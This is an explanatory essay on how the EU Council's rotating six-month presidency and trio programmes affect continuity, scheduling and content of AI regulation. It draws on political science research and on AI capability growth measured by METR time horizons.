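# Rotating Leadership and the Long-Term Oversight of Advanced AI

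## Rotating chairs and what AI oversight must keep constant

With a rotating chair, the members of a body take turns running its meetings, each for a fixed period and in an order they settle beforehand. Europe's model is the Council of the EU, where ministers and officials from the 27 member states negotiate and adopt EU laws. A different state takes the chair every six months. Ireland has it until 31 December 2026, followed by Lithuania and then Greece. Journalists often call this "the presidency of the EU", which is misleading because the state in the chair runs only the Council's meetings. It does not run the European Commission, the EU's executive, or chair the European Council, a separate body in which heads of state and government meet.

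The Council negotiated the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, under this system. Several other bodies that deal with AI also change their chair or host every six months or every year. Advanced AI will need oversight for much longer than that, so it matters what a change of chair interrupts and what continues.

### Who chairs what, and why for six months

The presidency belongs to a country rather than a person. While Ireland holds it, Irish ministers chair most meetings of ministers, an Irish diplomat chairs Coreper (the committee of ambassadors that prepares those meetings), and Irish officials chair most of the working parties, the groups of national officials who negotiate the detail of a proposed law before ministers see it. According to the Council of the EU, ministers meet in ten formations, with about 150 working groups below them. Romania's term in 2019 involved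 more than 3,000 meetings, according to Coman, Costa and Sierens (2024) in *The Council Presidency in EU Studies*. The chair has to be neutral, so the country also sends a second and usually more junior delegate to argue its national position, as Hayes-Renshaw (2007) describes in *From Procedural Chore to Political Prestige*. The Secretariat, a permanent staff, eases the handover by sitting beside whoever is in the chair. Every three successive presidencies also form a "trio" with a joint 18-month programme, which should give "some degree of continuity", according to the EP Think Tank (2019), the European Parliament's research service.

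Turns in the chair originally lasted three months, half their present length. When six states founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951, the Dutch insisted on a council of ministers as a counterweight to its powerful new executive, the High Authority. Hayes-Renshaw calls chairing this council a chore, and the six agreed to share it in alphabetical order. *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, by Italy's Department for European Affairs, dates the first turn, West Germany's, to September to December 1952. When the same six states founded the European Economic Community in 1957, they kept the rotation and doubled each turn to six months. Hayes-Renshaw takes the longer term as a hint that governments no longer saw the job as merely a duty, but gives no reason related to the work itself, such as how long a law takes to negotiate.

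Reformers have tried to lengthen the Council presidency's six-month term. Häge (2019), in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, recounts that the Tindemans report of 1975 recommended twelve months to improve coherence and continuity. Four years later, a report by a committee of "Three Wise Men" complained of a virtual breakdown in the Council's work under some bad presidencies, but the term remained six months.

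EU governments took two chairs out of the rotation. Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, the European Council has elected its own president for two and a half years, renewable once, and the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs, who serves five years, has chaired the meetings of foreign ministers. Häge's explanation is that rotation is a particular problem where the work needs a long time horizon and a consistent policy. The European Council sets direction for the medium and long term, and foreign ministers deal with disputes that last for years. The oversight of advanced AI seems to have more in common with those two jobs than with the Council's usual work.

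### Why states rotate, and the usual complaint

Equality is the oldest reason for rotating the chair. Malta, with just over half a million people, gets the same six-month term as Germany, with more than 80 million. The Council of the EU also argues in an explainer that rotation builds trust because each country knows it will chair sooner or later. Rotation creates some reciprocity too, since a state that abused the chair would have to sit under 26 others before its next turn.

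For oversight, the most interesting reason to rotate the chair is that nobody holds it long enough to capture it. After a crisis in the mid-1960s, governments stopped trusting the Commission to mediate between them and turned to the presidency. Hayes-Renshaw thinks it appealed to them partly because a rotating office would "not harbour rigid vested interests". Häge similarly argues that a presidency may openly favour its own priorities when setting the agenda, but rotation makes the bias temporary. This gives real protection to a body that watches a rich and fast-moving industry, because a company that had won over one chair would have to start again with the next.

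These reasons have not held up equally well. With six members, a country's turn came round every three years, and its officials could use what they had learned last time. With 27 members it comes round every 13.5 years, and Coman and colleagues observe that the key people have often left their posts by then. Twelve-month turns, as in the Tindemans report, would make this worse, because a country's turn would come round only every 27 years. The protection against capture has held up better because it depends on the length of each turn and hardly at all on how often a country gets one.

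Rotation also obliges members to accept each other's turns. In a June 2023 resolution, adopted by 442 votes to 144 with 33 abstentions, the European Parliament questioned whether Hungary could credibly hold the presidency in 2024, given its failure to comply with EU law and values. Hungary took the chair in July 2024, as scheduled.

The common complaint that every EU presidency brings its own priorities is easy to overstate, because a presidency inherits much of its programme, including files its predecessor left unfinished, rolling programmes and matters with a deadline. Events then disrupt the rest. When Germany held the chair in the first half of 1999, it had to deal with the war in Kosovo and the resignation of the entire Commission. Hayes-Renshaw agrees that the EU has suffered from chairs' differing priorities in the past, but Coman and colleagues conclude that no presidency has ever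 performed badly enough to endanger the functioning of the EU.

That last finding is reassuring about the EU as a whole, but much less so about any single subject. The Council can function well while work on one file, which could be AI, stalls until a more interested chair takes over.

### Making law, applying law, setting agendas

How much a change of chair disrupts AI policy depends on the kind of work. Law-making is vulnerable while the Council is negotiating a text with the European Parliament, because its position is still only a draft and the chair controls the drafting. Once the two adopt the text, it binds everyone until another law amends it, whoever is in the chair.

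Member states advise on and coordinate the application of the AI Act through the European Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board), and the AI Office, a Commission department, supervises general-purpose AI models. Both face a stream of new models for as long as the law is in force. People and files, rather than the text of the law, have to carry this work from one year to the next. Of all the AI work that rotating bodies do, it most resembles the long-running business for which governments gave the foreign ministers a permanent chair.

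International agenda-setting is looser than either, so rotation can change more here. Governments have held a series of AI summits, each with a new host, and the summit declarations are not treaties. The next host can keep, rename or drop a predecessor's theme, so a commitment survives only if somebody keeps raising it.

### Four tests of continuity

"Continuity" is too vague to check on its own, but it splits into four tests. An oversight body can pass one of them while failing another.

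The simplest requirement is attention, which means keeping the issue on the agenda when the chair changes. In November 2025, while Denmark held the chair, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. Cyprus took over on 1 January 2026, and the proposal then depended on Cyprus for meeting time, whatever other priorities Cyprus had for its six-month term.

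The test of substance is whether positions and commitments survive a change of chair. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. That promise passes the test if later hosts still ask the companies whether they have kept it. A body may change its position because the evidence has changed, and with AI it often should, but it fails the test if its position changes only because the chair has.

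Memory means knowledge and records. Suppose a developer explains to the AI Office in spring how it tested a model for dangerous abilities, then releases a successor in autumn. The officials who assess the successor need the earlier explanation, and ideally a colleague who remembers which part of it was unconvincing. The loss of a record can go unnoticed, because officials may not know it existed.

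Enforcement decisions on individual cases should be the same under any chair. If the AI Office investigates a company whose largest European operation is in the country chairing the AI Board, the result should not differ from what it would have been a year earlier. The best argument for rotation is that six months is too short to capture an institution, but that argument is weakest here because six months may be long enough to stall one case.

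### How far AI moves in one term

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI runs.

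Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) over *m* months. METR (2026) gave a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025.

| Period | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
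|---|---|---|
| One presidency (6 months) | about 3-fold | about 1.8-fold |
| One trio (18 months) | 32-fold | about 6-fold |
| Two years | about 100-fold | about 11-fold |

This calculation extends a trend and is not a forecast. If the trend continued for the 13.5 years between one Irish presidency and the next, the horizon would double 45 times, growing from one hour to some four billion years. The trend has to slow at some point, but the calculation can't show when.

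Over shorter periods the doubling time looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error would turn the 32-fold growth over a trio into something between 23-fold and 47-fold. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. METR also has little data on how long people take on long tasks. In the January 2026 version, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

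The meaning of a given multiple is more contentious. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises almost regularly with task length, so the objection applies more to the early part of the trend than to today's models, whose horizons are well past 30 minutes.

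Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious problem for anyone using the table. He compared estimates derived from METR's measure with data on the work that staff at OpenAI and Google actually give their models. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports similar evidence from METR's newer tasks. When METR asked models to design evaluations for its research, its staff judged none of the results good enough to use, although the best had improved a good deal within a year. The multiples are therefore probably too high for messy work, but they are more accurate for well-specified software tasks, which include much of what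 worries overseers about cyberattacks.

Even the slower rates make a delay more serious. Häge points out that a single presidency can hold up a matter by six months at most, so other governments seldom find it worth the trouble to fight over the agenda. That attitude is sensible for most Council business. But if a working party set an AI file aside in June and reopened it in January, the horizon would have roughly tripled at METR's current rate and nearly doubled at the old one. Some of the models the working party had been discussing would already have successors.

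## What a six-month chair can change

In practice, the chair controls a working party's meetings and so can shelve an AI file for six months. The chair also drafts the compromise texts on which governments try to agree. Häge (2017), in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, points out that researchers call both "agenda-setting power", although they work differently. Scheduling power is control over time, meaning which groups meet, when, for how long and on what subject. Proposal-making power is influence over content, and it comes from writing the compromise. A chair can use the first to stall a law by denying it meetings, without changing its text, and the second to shape a law that gets plenty of meetings.

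### How a file gets a meeting room

By custom, the chair controls the Council's timetable, though it has little formal power to do so. The EU treaties let any member state, or the Commission, call for a Council meeting, and the Council's rules of procedure let them add items to the agenda. But the same rules require each presidency to prepare its timetable and ministerial agendas well before its term, which would be impossible if governments kept calling extra meetings. The 2006 edition of the Council's handbook for presidencies tells the chair to consider other delegations' requests carefully but leaves the timetable to the chair.

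Most of this freedom lies below the level of ministers. The number of ministerial meetings hardly varies, but the presidency has a good deal of leeway over whether a working group meets. Hungary's 2024 term had 1,500 working group meetings and 37 meetings of ministers, according to Andrássy University Budapest's *Report of the Workshop "Taking stock of the Hungarian EU Presidency 2024"*. That is about 40 meetings of officials for every meeting of ministers, and officials usually settle most of a law's provisions.

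Häge pieced together how presidencies allocate meeting time, mainly from interviews with two officials who had done this work for different countries. Months before the term begins, future working party chairs request meeting rooms and interpreters, generally more than the Council has. A coordinator at the presidency country's permanent representation, the equivalent of an embassy to the EU, matches requests to supply. The coordinator works with a unit of the Secretariat and has the authority of the ambassador who chairs Coreper. Working party chairs who want more time have to argue for it. When requests conflict, the coordinator can arbitrate, and an important criterion is which request does more for the presidency's priorities. The timetable keeps changing throughout the term, so a file can gain or lose meetings at any point.

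Suppose the officials negotiating an AI law want eight extra half-days of meetings in the autumn, and the fisheries group wants the same rooms. If the presidency has made fisheries a priority and has barely mentioned AI, the AI law is delayed without anyone having to argue or vote against it. *Entrepreneurs of Compromise?* (Vaznonytė, 2022) mentions other methods for a chair who actively dislikes a file, including staying silent on the topic and presenting proposals that other states cannot accept.

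Presidencies decide a lot of this early. The provisional agendas for Denmark's term (Council of the EU, 2025) gave the ministers' meeting of 18 July an item on how Denmark would handle "the simplification agenda". Denmark had already made room for the subject when the Digital Omnibus on AI, one of the laws that came out of the EU's simplification drive, arrived four months later.

### How much attention follows the chair

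To find out whether all this affects how the Council spends its time, Häge tested whether the Council's attention shifts when the chair changes, as it should if chairs direct it. Häge decided against comparing each presidency's declared priorities with its meetings, because presidency programmes differ too much in length, structure and detail for word counts to mean the same thing in each. Britain's programme in 2005 had 1,510 words, and Italy's in 2014 had 27,488.

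The Secretariat supplied spreadsheets of meetings on Council premises from January 1995 to December 2014, with 78,959 entries. Many were not working party meetings, so Häge coded the titles by hand, dropped those entries, removed duplicates and checked the coding against the Council's official lists of its groups. The files give the length of meetings in half-day slots. Häge added these up by month for 17 policy areas and left out August, when few meetings take place, which leaves 220 months across 40 presidencies. The measure of attention is an area's share of all working party time in a given month.

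An area's share can drift for years for reasons that have nothing to do with any one chair. Häge therefore fitted a smooth trend line to each area, using 40% of the months at a time, and subtracted it. The statistical model then divides up what remains:

Attentionₜ = α + γₚ + δₘ + εₜ

Attentionₜ is how far the area's share in month *t* lies above or below its trend, in percentage points. The constant α is the average of these deviations and is close to zero. The term γₚ is a shift common to all the months of presidency *p*, so it includes anything particular to, say, the Danish term of 2002. The term δₘ is a shift common to the same calendar month in every year, and is included because the Council's work is seasonal. The error εₜ is what remains in a single month.

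The model assumes that the effects of the 40 presidencies follow a normal distribution around zero, and it estimates the standard deviation of that distribution rather than a separate effect for each presidency. It does the same for calendar months and for the error. The presidency's share of the variation is its variance (the standard deviation squared) divided by the sum of all three variances.

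For example, in General Affairs, the area that includes coordination across the Council, Häge's online appendix to *The Scheduling Power of the EU Council Presidency* gives standard deviations of 0.94 for presidencies, 1.10 for calendar months and 1.61 for the error. Squaring these gives variances of 0.88, 1.21 and 2.59, which add up to 4.69. Presidencies therefore account for about 19% of the total variance, seasons for 26% and one-off monthly movements for 55%.

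The article reports that presidencies account for about 37% of the variation in research, 29% in telecommunications, 29% in development and 28% in fisheries. It puts environment at 0%, education, youth and culture at 6%, transport at 10%, and every other area above 10%. Most of these figures are higher than the appendix supports. In Foreign Affairs, for example, the standard deviation for the presidency is 1.05, and the other two are 2.74 and 2.43. Their squares are 1.10, 7.51 and 5.90, so the presidency's share is about 8%. The published shares most likely come from unsquared standard deviations. In research, dividing 0.53 by the sum of 0.53, 0.07 and 0.84 gives the published 37%, while using the squares gives 28%.

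The table compares the published shares with shares calculated from the squares. The last column gives the range when the trend line uses 20% or 80% of the months at a time, two variations that Häge also ran.

| Policy area | Published share | Share from squared deviations | Range with other trend lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 37% | 28% | 9% to 29% |
| Telecommunications | 29% | 27% | 18% to 33% |
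| Development | 29% | 21% | 13% to 22% |
| Fisheries | 28% | 21% | 13% to 25% |
| General Affairs | above 10% | 19% | 8% to 27% |
| Foreign Affairs | above 10% | 8% | 2% to 14% |
| Budget | above 10% | 4% | 0% to 8% |
| Transport | 10% | 2% | 0% to 5% |
| Education, youth and culture | 6% | 1% | 0% to 3% |
| Environment | 0% | 0% | 0% to 1% |

With the squares, five areas fall below 10%, compared with two in the published figures. Häge's main conclusion still holds in a weaker form, because the chair matters a good deal in some areas and barely at all in others.

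Research looks much less dependent on the chair when the trend line can bend more. Even the narrowest window covers 44 months, or about eight presidencies, so the trend line should absorb only a modest part of any swing that lasts a single term. Most of the swings in research must therefore have lasted longer than one term. They may reflect the EU's large research funding programmes, which governments renegotiate every several years whoever is in the chair.

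Telecommunications holds up better, and it is the most relevant area for AI because the Council negotiated the AI Act in its telecommunications working party. The standard deviation is 0.39 percentage points, which Häge equates to 29% of the area's average share, so that average must be about 1.3% of working party time. Telecommunications gets about 1.7% in a term one standard deviation above the average and just under 1% in a term one standard deviation below it. A fairly keen chair therefore spends nearly twice as much time on the area as a fairly indifferent one.

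The 27% share describes single months, but a law takes many months of work. Over a term, random monthly movements mostly cancel out, but the effect of a chair's lack of interest remains. If the model's errors are independent from month to month, averaging over the five or six working months of a term raises the presidency's share in telecommunications to about 70%, leaving trend and season aside.

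Häge acknowledges that the analysis cannot show how much of this is the chair's own doing. It is a "hoop test", the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's term for a test that a hypothesis must pass to stay in the running but that cannot prove it. Finding no presidency effect would have ruled out the idea of scheduling power, but the effect Häge found shows only that attention shifts along with the chair, since the model does not measure what any chair wanted. Outside events that lasted about six months would look the same. Häge thinks that many outside pressures last much less or much longer than that, but accepts that the estimates may overstate the chair's influence.

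The timing of new proposals raises a similar problem. Vaznonytė cites Van Gruisen and Crombez (2021), who found that the Commission tends to bring proposals forward when the presidency's priorities are close to its own. Some of the extra meetings under a keen chair may therefore result from what the Commission chose to send at that time.

### Whose priorities they are

Häge's test leaves out the priorities themselves. Vaznonytė (2020), in *The rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU*, coded presidency programmes from 1997 to 2017 by hand, which Häge had avoided doing. Some policies keep about the same weight in every programme, while the weight of others changes a good deal between presidencies. Vaznonytė then looked for explanations in domestic politics and in each country's position towards the EU. The best explanation was how much the issue mattered to the government in office.

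If that holds for AI, its place in the Council's 2027 timetable will depend partly on the domestic priorities of the Lithuanian and Greek governments. Voters in both countries will have chosen those governments with little thought for AI oversight in the rest of Europe.

In the later paper, Vaznonytė estimates that the agendas of successive presidencies since the Lisbon Treaty differ by only about 30% on average, with the rest inherited. Foreign affairs and macroeconomic policy stay fairly stable, while regional policy and civil rights vary more. These figures measure emphasis in written programmes, not meeting time. They fit Häge's finding that the chair's influence depends heavily on the subject.

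The Lisbon Treaty left the rotating chair in charge of most of the Council's working parties. Häge reports that Warntjen's interviews with practitioners, in *The elusive goal of continuity?* (2013), suggest the chair's power over the Council's own agenda had not weakened much after the treaty. *Looking ahead to the 2026 Irish Presidency*, from the IIEA, a Dublin think tank, describes the role as arguably less significant since 2009, when the European Council got a permanent president, which is true at the level of heads of government.

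A chair's influence also depends on which files are ready to schedule. When Poland took over in January 2025, a month after a new Commission had entered office, few legislative files were ready (Zając 2025, *Poland at the helm*). Poland built its term around security. Zając concludes that a presidency succeeds in combining national and European concerns when it finds a common European side to the topics that matter at home. AI should meet that condition under almost any government, because a chair can present it as a matter of security, industry or rights. Two chairs who both make AI a priority may therefore spend their time on quite different parts of it.

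A presidency's declared priorities seem to affect results as well as programmes. Cross and Vaznonytė (2020), in *Can we do what we say we will do?*, found that Council negotiations tend to be shorter when the presidency gives more weight to a policy area and its government is effective. This effect is independent of the Commission's own priorities. An AI law would therefore probably move faster under a chair that prioritises it and has an effective government, but a rotating system chooses the chair without regard to either.

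This result calls for a little caution. Governments like to finish things during their terms, so a presidency may prioritise a law because it is already close to agreement, which would also make priorities and speed go together. Warntjen's *Overcoming gridlock* (2013), on occupational safety laws that passed through 12 presidencies, gives better evidence that priorities come first. As Häge recounts, chairs who gave the subject priority scheduled more working party meetings on it.

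### Where the chair made no difference

A country that chairs a body does not always steer it. Alexandrova and Timmermans, in *National interest versus the common good* (2013), studied the European Council when the rotating presidency still prepared its meetings. According to the Comparative Agendas Project's summary of their method, they compared the Council's conclusions with the speeches in which five national governments set out their plans each year. If a country used the chair to push its domestic agenda, the subjects in its speeches should have taken up more of the conclusions during its term. They found that holding the chair made no difference overall.

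Häge leaves open whether this null result carries over to the Council, where there is more room on the agenda. There is good reason to think it doesn't. Heads of government meet only a few times a year and each watches the agenda closely, so a chair who tried to skew it would meet resistance from all the others. Nobody watches 1,500 working group meetings that closely. The chair therefore seems to have the most power over how meeting time is allocated where each scheduling decision looks least important.

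The European Council can also press for progress on laws. Bressanelli, Koop and colleagues (2025) studied EU laws and proposals from 1999 to 2024, interviewed decision-makers, and found that heads of state or government regularly mention specific laws in their conclusions and try to speed them up or unblock them. This gives a neglected AI file a second way back onto the timetable, if leaders notice the neglect. They are more likely to notice a stalled law than a working party that has stopped discussing the latest models.

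### How a chair shapes the text

When governments disagree about a clause, the chair usually writes a compromise. No formal rule gives the chair this right, but delegations expect it. Most laws need only a qualified majority in the Council (at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population), so the text doesn't have to satisfy every government. The chair usually knows more than anyone else about how far each government will move, so it can look for a version that wins enough support and is closer to its own preference.

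The chair then speaks for the Council in trilogues, the negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission. Vaznonytė describes how a presidency can bring a deal back to the other governments as a hard-fought compromise, which makes it awkward for them to reopen. The share of EU laws that went through a trilogue rose from fewer than 10% in 2005 to about 75% in 2016.

Other governments have defences against the chair. They can offer a rival text if the chair's version looks unfair, or stall until a friendlier country takes over. They can sound out the Parliament themselves, and the Commission has its own people in the trilogue. Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, adds that the chair's advantage in information may shrink as participants learn each other's positions during talks.

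This influence is hard to measure because a researcher needs to know what would have happened under a different chair. Warntjen illustrates one way of working that out with a committee of seven members, numbered from left to right by the policy they prefer. The current policy lies to the left of them all, and changing it takes five votes. Any move to the right needs members 3 to 7. Of these, member 3 gains least from change and can hold out, so under hard bargaining the outcome is member 3's preferred policy. If member 5 is in the chair and the outcomes of many such votes are consistently closer to member 5's preferred policy than this model predicts, holding the chair is probably the reason.

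Warntjen also used a second baseline, in which governments look for the outcome that suits the group best. Political scientists disagree about which baseline fits the Council, so an effect that appears against both is more convincing. His analysis controls for support from the Commission and the Parliament, since a chair may succeed because of its allies rather than its position. He found that a government gains from holding the presidency during the final stages of a law.

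Schalk, Torenvlied and colleagues found in *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making* (2007) that the presidency adds to a state's bargaining power, but only at the end of decision-making. Thomson found in *The Council Presidency in the European Union* (2008) that outcomes were closer to the position of the state that held the chair when the Council adopted the law. Warntjen reports that this result was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if the chair had no influence, chance would produce a result at least that strong up to one time in ten.

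These three studies are less independent than they look, because they all use the same dataset. It covers 66 Commission proposals pending between 1999 and 2001, and places every government's position and the final outcome on a scale from 0 to 100 for each disputed issue. The other two studies compare distances across issues. Warntjen objects to this because the two most extreme positions on any issue are always 100 points apart, so a 20-point move on a minor detail counts as much as one on a central part of a law. He worked issue by issue instead and still found the late advantage for the chair.

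Häge calls these effects "rather modest". The clearest gain is financial. In *Who gets what, when, and how revisited* (2010), Aksoy found that states holding the presidency during budget negotiations received a larger share of the budget. The dataset also covers an EU of 15 members. Arregui and Thomson suggest in *States' bargaining success in the European Union* (2009) that the chair's influence may have weakened when ten more states joined in 2004. With 27 members, the chair probably has less influence now than these studies found.

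Voting records point the same way but are harder to interpret. *Voting Behavior in the Council of the European Union* covers votes on 1,038 legislative acts between January 2007 and June 2014. Members of the current trio were more likely than others to vote in favour. The paper attributes this mainly to the trio's power over the agenda, which would mean that more of the laws put to a vote are ones its members like. But states may also vote for laws during their turn to make it look like a success.

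### Why chairs hold back

The norm of neutrality partly explains why the effects on content are small. Under the 2006 handbook, a presidency should be "neutral and impartial", which is easier when a second delegate argues the national case. But the norm covers only part of the chair's work. Häge shows that the same handbook allows a presidency to choose which subjects to put first, partly to set a political tone for its six months. Delegations consider it normal for a chair to push its priorities, but they see pushing its preferred outcome as cheating.

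No court enforces neutrality, so the penalty for breaking it is a loss of trust, and some governments take the chair with little trust to lose. *When The Renegade Takes The Wheel* (Czina, 2026) describes the harsh criticism that Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, received when he presented the Hungarian presidency's programme to the European Parliament in October 2024. Hungary still ran its 1,500 working group meetings. The Council's ordinary business evidently doesn't require other governments to like the chair, although a distrusted chair will find it harder to persuade them to accept a compromise.

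Some researchers see the presidency as a burden. In Warntjen's summary of their argument, a government may give up its own demands to close a deal because everyone judges a presidency by how much it gets done. *The Presidency Effect* describes states that change their policy stance while in the chair, although no formal rule requires it. If such a state had been in the minority, its change of position can decide the outcome.

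This seems to conflict with the evidence that chairs gain in the final stages, but both findings can be true because the bargaining studies measure an average over many issues. A government may give way on the few issues where it stood nearly alone, and use its drafting power on the many where a majority was already close to its view. The first case deserves more attention in AI policy than it gets. A state that has blocked a strict rule for two years may drop its objection while it holds the chair, and the rule then becomes law partly because of when that state's term fell.

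Kleine, in *Knowing your limits* (2013), suggests that neutrality can also affect scheduling. As Häge reports it, she argues that chairs deliberately keep off the agenda the proposals whose content they most want to shape. A chair with a strong stake in a proposal would have trouble presenting itself as an honest broker, and delegations would suspect its compromises. Keeping the proposal off the agenda protects the chair's credibility on everything else.

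A country with a large AI industry and firm views on how to regulate it has the most reason to spend time on AI as chair, but on Kleine's account it also has the most reason to avoid the subject. AI files would then get their meetings from chairs with a milder interest. Häge's model cannot show whether this happens, because it detects changes in meeting time without distinguishing chairs that promote a subject from chairs that avoid it.

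The findings of Cross and Vaznonytė, and Warntjen's occupational safety case, suggest that chairs mostly give time to subjects they care about. But Kleine's argument is about what governments want in particular clauses, not just which subjects they care about. A government could well make "trustworthy AI" a priority and still leave the one AI file that affects its own companies to its successor. Settling the question would require comparing each government's position on each file with the meetings it scheduled.

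### What steady attention would need

A chair's power over scheduling looks larger than its influence over content. In telecommunications, meeting time varies with the chair by about 29% of its average, though outside events may explain part of that. The effect on content is modest, appears only late in negotiations, and may have shrunk since the studies measured it. No study puts both effects on one scale, so this ranking is a judgement. The rules support it, since they explicitly give the chair control of the timetable, while the chair's influence over content rests on custom and is limited by the norm of neutrality.

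Researchers tend to find this reassuring. In a review published after the 2017 article, Häge argues that a presidency that arranges the agenda by its own priorities brings collective benefits with little harm to other states, whereas the power to make proposals biases outcomes with little or no benefit to them. That seems right for most Council business. If agriculture gets more time this year and transport gets more next year, laws on both eventually pass and no state loses much.

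This reasoning assumes that a law is equally useful whenever it passes. But a proposal to postpone deadlines, such as the one in the Digital Omnibus on AI, loses its value once those deadlines have passed, so decisions about how much meeting time to give it also affect what the law can do. Delay can also weaken oversight, since companies may widely release a new kind of model while officials put off discussing it.

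The two powers also differ in how often they matter. A chair's advantage over the text comes at the end of a negotiation, so it can affect a law for a term or two, and then the text is fixed until somebody amends it. The attention a subject gets can change with every six-month term, for as long as the subject needs overseeing. If presidencies vary as Häge's model assumes, about one in six will give telecommunications at least 29% less than its usual share of time. Over ten years, or 20 presidencies, there would be about three such terms, and the chance of having none is about 3%. The time given to AI probably varies more than the time given to telecommunications as a whole. Häge notes that a broad area's share is steadier because one issue gains time when another loses it, and a single subject has no such offset.

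Environmental policy shows one way to stop this. A single working party handles all of the EU's internal environmental business and by convention meets every week. Häge suggests, as an explanation still to be tested, that this may be why the chair makes no difference to the area's meeting time. His estimate of the chair's effect is very imprecise, but it stays at or near zero whichever trend line he uses. If AI had a standing weekly meeting, the coordinator would no longer decide whether to meet.

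A regular meeting schedule would not settle what officials discuss. Environmental officials met every week under every chair, but Warntjen's *Steering the Union* (2007) found that the Council took more first-reading decisions on environmental law when the parties governing the presidency country attached more importance to the environment.

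## What trio programmes add

EU governments introduced the trio's joint programme in 2007 to limit how much priorities change with the chair. In theory, the second and third chairs are less inclined to drop what the first one started because they helped choose it.

### Planning together, chairing one at a time

In June 2002, with a large enlargement approaching, the European Council asked presidencies to work more closely together. Six of them then wrote a single programme for 2004 to 2006, and the two that shared a calendar year worked as a "team". Governments found it difficult to cooperate over three years, according to *Beyond continuity* (Vieira and Kajnč Lange, 2012). In September 2006 the Council changed its rules of procedure to replace the three-year plan with 18-month programmes, each shared by three presidencies. Germany, which was due to take the chair in January 2007, suggested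 that Portugal and Slovenia join it in the new format straight away. The first trio therefore began almost three years before the Lisbon Treaty took effect, although many accounts credit the treaty with inventing the format.

Drafting a programme largely means merging national wish lists. For development policy, each member of the first trio listed the items it wanted, with 22 on Portugal's list and four on Slovenia's. German officials asked each partner separately to reconsider its list before all three met. The Commission also takes part, and ministers endorse the result. Ireland, Lithuania and Greece, the current trio, wrote their programme with the Council's Secretariat, and the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Trio programme* page describes it as a "high-level agenda".

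Trio members have few duties to each other. Under the 2006 rules, they had only to prepare the programme and submit it to the Council at least a month before their joint term. The 2009 rules added that the other two members assist the chair in all its responsibilities and can take over certain tasks at its request. *Consistency and diversity* (Batory and Puetter, 2013) notes that the Lisbon Treaty does not specify what a trio is responsible for. A chair that ignores a passage of the programme therefore lets down its two partners without clearly breaking a rule. Recent trios have also missed the one-month deadline. Ministers endorsed the programme of Poland, Denmark and Cyprus on 17 December 2024, two weeks before it took effect (Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU, *Press release by the Secretariat of the Cyprus Presidency*, 2024).

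Each chair still writes its own six-month programme, sets the ministerial agendas and keeps all of its scheduling power. The joint programme sets only broader themes and priorities, according to IIEA's *How does the Presidency work in practice*. A country starts forming its priorities about two years before its term, so the national and joint programmes develop side by side. Poland published its six-month programme on 10 December 2024, as Agence Europe's *Polish Presidency of EU Council wants to focus on technological sovereignty* reported. The Secretariat sent round the joint programme for endorsement the next day.

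The three governments in a trio plan together, but only one chairs at a time. In the autumn of 2026, Lithuanian officials can ask for an extra working party meeting on AI, but Irish officials decide whether it takes place. From January 2027 Lithuania decides, and Ireland can only remind it of what the two agreed.

The arrangement also has gaps between trios. In the ten years from the start of Ireland's term, the chair will change hands 19 times, including six times between trios. The current programme ends on 31 December 2027. *Priorities of the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU 2026/II* (2026), from EBD, a German network of pro-European organisations, lists Italy, Latvia and Luxembourg as the next trio.

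### Did laws pass faster?

*The Trio Presidency and the Efficiency of Council Decision-Making* (van Gruisen, 2019) tests whether trios made the Council more efficient. Van Gruisen knew of no earlier statistical study of the question. His data cover 1,927 proposals for regulations, directives and decisions from 2000 to 2012. For each one, he counted the days from its arrival at the Council to the first agreement there, excluding later rounds with the Parliament. If chairs tend to let each other's work lapse, a joint programme should shorten that time.

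His first method was an interrupted time series, which checks whether a trend jumps at the moment a rule changes. Van Gruisen averaged the waiting times of all the proposals that arrived in each month, then fitted one line to the 30 months before January 2007 and another to the 30 months after. Leaving out the controls for season and for the number of proposals, the model is:

ln(expected days) = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

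T counts months from January 2007, and X is 0 before that date and 1 after it. β₂ is the jump, and β₃ is any change in the slope. Van Gruisen estimated β₂ at −0.18. Because the model works in logarithms, this multiplies the expected wait by e^−0.18, or about 0.84. Proposals that arrived just after the change therefore took about 16% less time to reach a first agreement than the old trend predicted. Van Gruisen cites Häge's figures, which put the average wait in 2006 at 430 days, and 16% of that is about 70 days. The estimate for β₃ was close to zero, so the gain was a one-time drop in the wait.

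For individual proposals, van Gruisen used a survival model, which compares all the proposals still pending at a given moment and estimates which factors raise the rate at which they reach agreement. The hazard ratio for the trio was 1.51, meaning that at any moment a pending proposal was 51% more likely to reach agreement under the trio system than before it.

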